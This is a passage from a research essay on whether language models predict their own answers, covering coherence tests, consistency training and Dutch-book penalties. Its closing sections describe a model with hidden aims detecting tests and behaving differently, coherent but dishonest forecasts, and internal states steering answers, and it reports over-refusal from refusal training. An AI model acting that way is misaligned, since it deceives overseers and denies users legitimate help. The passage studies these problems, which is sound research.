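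But this compares two sets of samples, and Llama never states a probability. A model might predict "a" in 70% of its runs and still answer "50%" when asked for the chance of an "a".

A model's behaviour can differ greatly from what it describes. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat always answered "heads" when asked to flip a coin and "4" when asked to roll a die. Each prompt was sampled only five times, but a fair coin gives five heads in a row only once in 32 attempts on average, and a fair die gives five fours once in 7,776. A model that answers this way should give a real coin a 50% chance of landing heads but put its own chance of saying "heads" close to 100%.

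In an example from *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), a prompt told a small Qwen model to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%. It could usually name the distribution it was supposed to follow, and larger models sampled no better. As with GPT-4o's failed 70/30 split, a correct self-prediction would have been the model's actual probability of answering "heads", 67.8%, rather than the 0.5% in the prompt.

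*SelfReflect* (2025) tests whether 20 models can summarise the whole range of answers they might give. A good summary might say that the answer is probably Paris but could be Toulouse or Marseille. The paper recommends drawing independent samples to get an honest summary. This can give an accurate q, but an outsider with the same samples could calculate it just as well.

Models have also misjudged whether their own answers agree. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, gave three OpenAI models number sequences with more than one valid continuation. The sequence 7, 11, 15, for example, can continue with 19 under one rule and 15 under another. They asked each model for the next number and, in a separate conversation, for the rule. The two answers agreed 67% of the time for the weakest model and 82% for GPT-4, far more often than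 if the models had chosen each answer independently from the valid ones.

They then showed each model its own number and rule and asked whether the two were consistent. The two weaker models said "yes" too often, and GPT-4 said it too rarely. Answering didn't require privileged access, since anyone could check the number against the rule. GPT-4 was the most consistent of the three but the worst at judging its own consistency.

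### How to test all four numbers together

None of these studies collects p, q, r1 and r0 from one model for the same event. To do so, Potash's method would mainly need to replace the hidden fact about the gazette with the model's own later answer. The design proposed below is based on the rules derived earlier.

Suppose a prompt says that a plant has a 50% chance of closing. Tomorrow the model will read one report from a source that is right 80% of the time, and will then answer "yes" or "no" to whether the plant will close. The experimenter now asks for four probabilities in separate calls:

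- p, that the plant will close
- q, that the model will say "yes" tomorrow
- r1, that the plant will close if the model says "yes"
- r0, that the plant will close if the model doesn't say "yes"

To find the correct q, the experimenter shows the model each possible report 100 times, in new conversations, and counts its answers. Say it answers "yes" 95 times after a report that the plant will close and 10 times after a report that it won't. The two reports are equally likely, so the correct q is the average of 0.95 and 0.10, or 0.525. The probability that the model says "yes" and the plant closes is

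0.5 × 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.39

The correct r1 is therefore 0.39/0.525, or about 0.74, and the correct r0 is 0.11/0.475, or about 0.23. The table compares these values with the answers of two imaginary models that both behave in this way:

| | p | q | r1 | r0 | p implied by the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
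| Model B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Model A correctly estimates what its "yes" would indicate but overestimates how often it will say "yes", so its numbers violate the total-probability rule. Model B has the same wrong q, but its r1 and r0 happen to compensate, so its four numbers are coherent. The experimenter therefore needs to check the rule and also compare q with how often the model actually says "yes". With 100 runs for each report, random error in that frequency would be about 2 percentage points.

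The later report is essential to the test. If q is wrong by some amount, the implied p is wrong by that amount multiplied by r1 − r0. If the model's answer varied only because of random sampling, r1 and r0 would be equal, and the implied p would be the same however wrong q was.

The experimenter should repeat the questions in several wordings, as Potash did, and also ask for all four numbers in one prompt. Judging by Andrews and Sarkar's results, the single prompt may well produce more coherent numbers. But a model that sees all four questions can choose three numbers and calculate the fourth without any self-knowledge.

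Two changes to the prompt would help show whether q is a prediction of the model's own answer. In one, the experimenter tells the model to answer "yes" only if it is more than 90% sure. A single report from this source can't raise its probability that high, so q should fall to 0 while p stays at 0.50. If q hardly changes but the model follows the instruction tomorrow, q doesn't take the instruction into account.

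In the other change, which concerns r1, the experimenter asks how likely the plant is to close if a separate program discards the model's answer and sends "yes" regardless of what is in the report. The correct probability is 0.50, because the forced "yes" carries no information about the plant. A model that still gives 0.74 incorrectly treats this intervention as evidence.

To look for privileged access, the experimenter would ask other models the same questions about the first model, including a closely related one and one trained on records of the first model's answers. Every model would need the same details about how the first model will answer, such as its temperature and whether it can reason first, since these affect q. If the first model refuses to answer in some runs, those runs count as "doesn't say 'yes'", and the question about r0 must make that clear.

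## Does training for coherence make a predictor right about itself?

The two imaginary models in the proposed test both put their chance of saying "yes" at 0.80, when it was actually 0.525. Ordinary training has trouble removing such errors because it scores each answer separately. When Model A gives the plant a 50% chance of closing in one conversation and implies 64% in three others, no single answer reveals the inconsistency.

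*Position* therefore proposes scoring groups of answers. The developer asks the model several related questions in separate conversations and computes a consistency score, φ, from all the answers together. Training then raises the average score, usually alongside an ordinary objective that keeps the answers useful. For the total-probability rule, one could use

φ = −(p − q·r1 − (1 − q)·r0)²

This score is 0 when the rule holds and negative otherwise. Model A scores about −0.019, so training would change its numbers. Model B scores 0 even though its q is wrong, so training would not change its numbers.

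The score can correct Model B only if it depends on the model's behaviour. *Position* uses such a score for a model's stated chance of answering correctly, but this requires someone to know the correct answers. A model's prediction about whether it will say "yes" is easier to score, because the developer only has to count how often it does. If q is the predicted probability of "yes" and f is the observed frequency, the score can be −(q − f)².

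### Two ways to close the same gap

That score improves when either q or f moves towards the other. *Position* distinguishes self-descriptive objectives, which change what a model reports about itself to fit its behaviour, from self-alignment objectives, which change its behaviour to fit the report.

Suppose the developer keeps the model's answers the same and trains q down to 0.525. The model is then right about itself and predicts closures as well as before. Now suppose she keeps q at 0.80 and trains the model to say "yes" more often. The least harmful way to do this is to have it say "yes" after every report that the plant will close and after 60% of the reports that it won't.

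| | Stated q | Actual frequency of "yes" | Chance that its answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.525 | 0.755 |
| Change the self-prediction | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.755 |
| Change the answers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Both repairs get a perfect score, but changing the answers makes the model wrong much more often. It would do even worse if it answered "yes" at random 80% of the time, regardless of the reports. Its answers would still match q, but only half of them would be right.

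Changing the answers makes sense if the self-description is the better guide. If the model had predicted that it would answer "yes" 50% of the time, the developer could have trained it to always follow the source's report, which would have made its answers right 80% of the time. But answering by coin toss would also produce "yes" half the time, so the score alone wouldn't lead the model to follow the reports.

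### Training descriptions and training behaviour

In *Self-CTRL*, several of the same researchers (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) have a model describe its behaviour in one conversation and then act in another, where it can't see the description. A scorer rates how well the description predicts the action. "Explanation training" makes high-scoring descriptions more likely, "behaviour training" does the same for high-scoring actions, and a mixed version does both.

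In one experiment, the model learned to imitate flips of 100 named coins with different biases. For half the coins, its training also included the bias as a number. For the other half, it saw only flips, and at first it was bad at stating those biases. Pres and colleagues then used explanation training on 40 of these coins, rewarding the model for stating a bias if its own flips were likely given that bias.

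R² measures the match between stated biases and the model's flips. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 if the model does no better than always stating the average, and negative if it does worse. For the 40 coins, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. For the ten coins left out of this training, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about as high as for a model that had been given the true biases of the other 90 coins.

This is close to a test of q, since it compares a stated probability with the model's own frequencies. But the prompt asked for the coin's bias, not the model's chance of producing heads. The model had learned to imitate the coins, so the two numbers were meant to be the same. The experiment doesn't show what would happen in a case like GPT-4o's, where the prompt specified a 70/30 split and the model always gave the same letter.

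The method would also need a change to work for a single "yes" or "no". To save computation, Pres and colleagues compare each candidate description with only the model's most likely output. A model that answers "yes" 52.5% of the time would get the best score by predicting "yes" with certainty. They note that averaging over many pairs of descriptions and outputs would better capture the whole distribution.

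In their other experiment, a small Llama model described which requests it would refuse, and a panel of AI judges scored its responses against the description. To test the effect of training, an outside model read the description and wrote new requests that Llama should refuse if the description was accurate. Llama refused 36% of them before training, 92% after explanation training and 62% after behaviour training.

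Behaviour training did more for safety. On a standard set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the share of harmless requests the model refused rose from 1% to 10%. A simpler method that rewarded good responses without showing the judge any self-description did slightly better than behaviour training on the 62% test, so the self-description may have contributed little there.

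*Position* suggested that each direction would help the other, because well-aligned models are easier to explain and explainable models are easier to control. The evidence for this is mixed. In another test, the outside model predicted refusals with and without Llama's description. Before any training, the descriptions increased the outside model's errors by 9%. After explanation training, they reduced its errors by 81%, but after behaviour training, they increased them by 29%.

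Training for consistency can also reward empty descriptions. Pres and colleagues found that models often settled on the principle "be safe" for every situation, which is hard to contradict but doesn't specify what the model will refuse. A model can also be perfectly consistent by predicting that it will refuse everything and then doing so. The researchers had to add rewards for engaging with requests, ask for descriptions in a fixed format, and limit how far the model could drift. They also needed both requests the model would refuse and requests it would comply with, because if it complies with everything in its training set, the scorer can't distinguish a vague rule about refusals from a precise one.

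### A bookmaker in the training loop

A Dutch book can be used as a training penalty as well as a measurement. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) sets a model's penalty equal to the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against its probabilities. The careless colleague who gave 0.75 to the bill passing and 0.30 to it failing would incur a penalty of 0.025, the trader's profit from selling him half a ticket on each outcome.

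The paper also gives a reason why more text wouldn't make a model coherent. Suppose Anna always writes that the bill will pass and Ben always writes that it will fail. Anna wrote 60% of the formal texts and 40% of the casual ones, and Ben wrote the rest. A model that has learned these texts perfectly will give the bill a probability of 0.6 when the question is formal and 0.4 when it is casual. A trader can then buy a ticket on the bill from the model at 40 cents and sell it back at 60. The model is right about the texts, where style is evidence of who is writing. But an editor's choice of style for the question is no evidence about the bill, and ordinary training never compares the two answers.

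Dragonevskiy trained a small Qwen model on factual questions, with and without the trader's penalty. The trader bet on a statement against its negation, and on the same statement in two question formats. In four runs with the penalty, the typical guaranteed profit from negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 without it. But in half of these runs, the model achieved this without distinguishing true statements from false ones. It either gave every statement a probability of about 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

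The repair was to add a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known. Eight of ten new runs then passed the stability test, with these averages over all ten:

| | Without the trader or the Brier penalty | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed profit from negations | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Guaranteed profit from two formats | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 83.2% | 84.8% |

The Brier penalty alone reduced the profit from negations to 0.118 but didn't reduce the profit from different formats, so the improvement across formats came from the trader. The method was less stable on a larger Qwen model, where one of four runs collapsed, though a few later runs with different settings did not. The paper has one author and has not been peer-reviewed, and it tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters.

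These experiments didn't include questions about the models' own answers. A trader could apply the same method to p, q, r1 and r0, which would penalise Model A but miss Model B, because Model B's numbers are coherent.

The training objective for Scientist AI is so far only a proposal. Bengio and colleagues require it to be zero when the predictor's answers match those of the ideal Bayesian reasoner, and positive otherwise. It would therefore penalize both inconsistent answers and coherent answers that the data don't support. A consistency score alone can't meet this requirement, because every coherent set of answers gets a perfect score.

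### Coherent and wrong

Here is a set of answers about the same plant that satisfies the total-probability rule exactly, although every number in it is wrong:

| | p | q | r1 | r0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| A coherent predictor | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The numbers satisfy the rule, since 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86. But this predictor gives high probabilities to the plant closing and to its own answer being "no", and it treats a "yes" from itself as strong evidence that the plant will stay open. A predictor that gave 0.50, 0.55, 0.74 and 0.23 would break the rule by about one percentage point but be far more accurate. Dragonevskiy makes the same point about a "coherent flat-earther", whom no one can exploit through logic alone.

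Joyce's accuracy argument still applies, since moving an incoherent set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set always lowers the total Brier penalty. Dragonevskiy extends this to predictors that enforce only some of the rules. Only the total is guaranteed to fall, so individual answers can get worse. Suppose a model gives a true statement 0.6 in one wording and 0.1 in another. Averaging them gives 0.35 for both, which reduces the total penalty from 0.97 to 0.845 but moves the first answer to the wrong side of 0.5.

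Dragonevskiy got a similar result when applying this correction to an untrained model. The model's accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on statements and their negations but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases.

Training for coherence can spread an error in a model's self-prediction to its prediction of the event. Model A's p of 0.50 is correct, and its only serious error is in q. If training changes p to fit the other three numbers, the model will become coherent by giving the plant a 64% chance of closing. It would be better to leave p alone and lower q, since a count of the model's answers would show that q is too high.

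Some researchers have nevertheless improved models' accuracy by making their answers fit together, without giving the models any correct answers. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why this works. They call a set of answers coherent if a pretrained model assigns the whole set a high probability, with each answer predictable from the others. This is different from obeying the probability axioms. They prove that favouring such sets is a way of favouring simple explanations, and that it gives the best worst-case guarantee of its kind when the pretrained model is the best available approximation to the process that produces correct answers.

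On this account, the accuracy comes from what the model has already learned about the world, so there is less reason to expect q to be accurate. A model's training text contains a lot about factories closing but may contain little about how often this model will say "yes" tomorrow. Unless its training included records of its own behaviour, a self-prediction that fits well with its other beliefs could still be inaccurate.

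### Incoherence as a warning

Incoherence is more informative than coherence, because if four numbers break the rule, at least one of them must be wrong. The size of the gap may also help locate the worst errors. In Potash's test of hidden facts, larger gaps tended to go with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62 within individual models.

Part of that correlation comes from how the gap is calculated. The gap is the difference between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other numbers, so any error in the direct answer also enters the gap. If the errors in the two answers were independent and followed the same bell curve, the size of the gap would correlate with the size of the direct answer's error at about 0.46, even if incoherence and error had no other connection. A developer could still use the gaps to choose which answers to check first, but they won't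 reveal an error that affects both answers equally.

Paleka and co-authors found a related pattern in forecasts of real events, where language-model forecasters that did worse on consistency checks also tended to have worse Brier scores. They tested earlier models, and comparing forecasters can't separate the effect of coherence from that of general ability, since a more capable model may do better on both measures.

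Incoherence also becomes a less useful warning once a developer trains a model to reduce it. In Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs, the gaps nearly vanished while the errors remained. Even without this training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had very low incoherence on most tests but was nearly certain about almost everything, including fictional cases where it had no basis for confidence. A developer who trains on some consistency checks should therefore keep others for testing and compare the model's answers with outcomes.

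### Coherent reports of something else

Coherence also doesn't guarantee honesty. Suppose the forecaster thinks the bill has a 20% chance of passing but wants to please its sponsors. If a colleague gives it 60%, she could answer every question about the bill as he would. Her answers would pass every consistency check, because the checks compare them with each other and not with what she believes.

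*Position* acknowledges that consistent behaviour and explanations don't by themselves establish honesty. It also warns that strong pressure for consistency could lead a model to develop a general picture of itself, which a model with hidden aims could use to recognise when someone is testing it and behave accordingly. The paper responds that deception becomes harder to maintain as the checks cover more situations.

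In Bengio and colleagues' design for Scientist AI, a predictor that reasons through intermediate claims has to state them in ordinary language and give each a probability, and those probabilities determine its final answer. If it gives a high probability to every step of an argument that a bank will fail but a low probability to the failure itself, the training objective penalises the inconsistency. People can also read the intermediate claims and ask about each one separately.

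Bengio and colleagues admit that this is only a partial solution. The predictor might have internal states that affect its answers but that it can't express as statements. It might then produce coherent explanations while those states steer the answers that matter most for safety. For this case, they rely on their argument that training would rarely produce the coordinated errors such steering needs. That argument depends on comparing the answers with the data, because a coherence check can't detect a false story that is consistent at every step.

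A model's false prediction about its own answers is easier to detect than a misreported forecast. If a model predicts that it will answer "yes" 80% of the time, anyone who can run it repeatedly can count how often it does. But a forecast about whether one particular plant will close has only one outcome to check it against, and either outcome is compatible with an actual credence of 20% or 60%, so it can't show whether the model misreported its credence.
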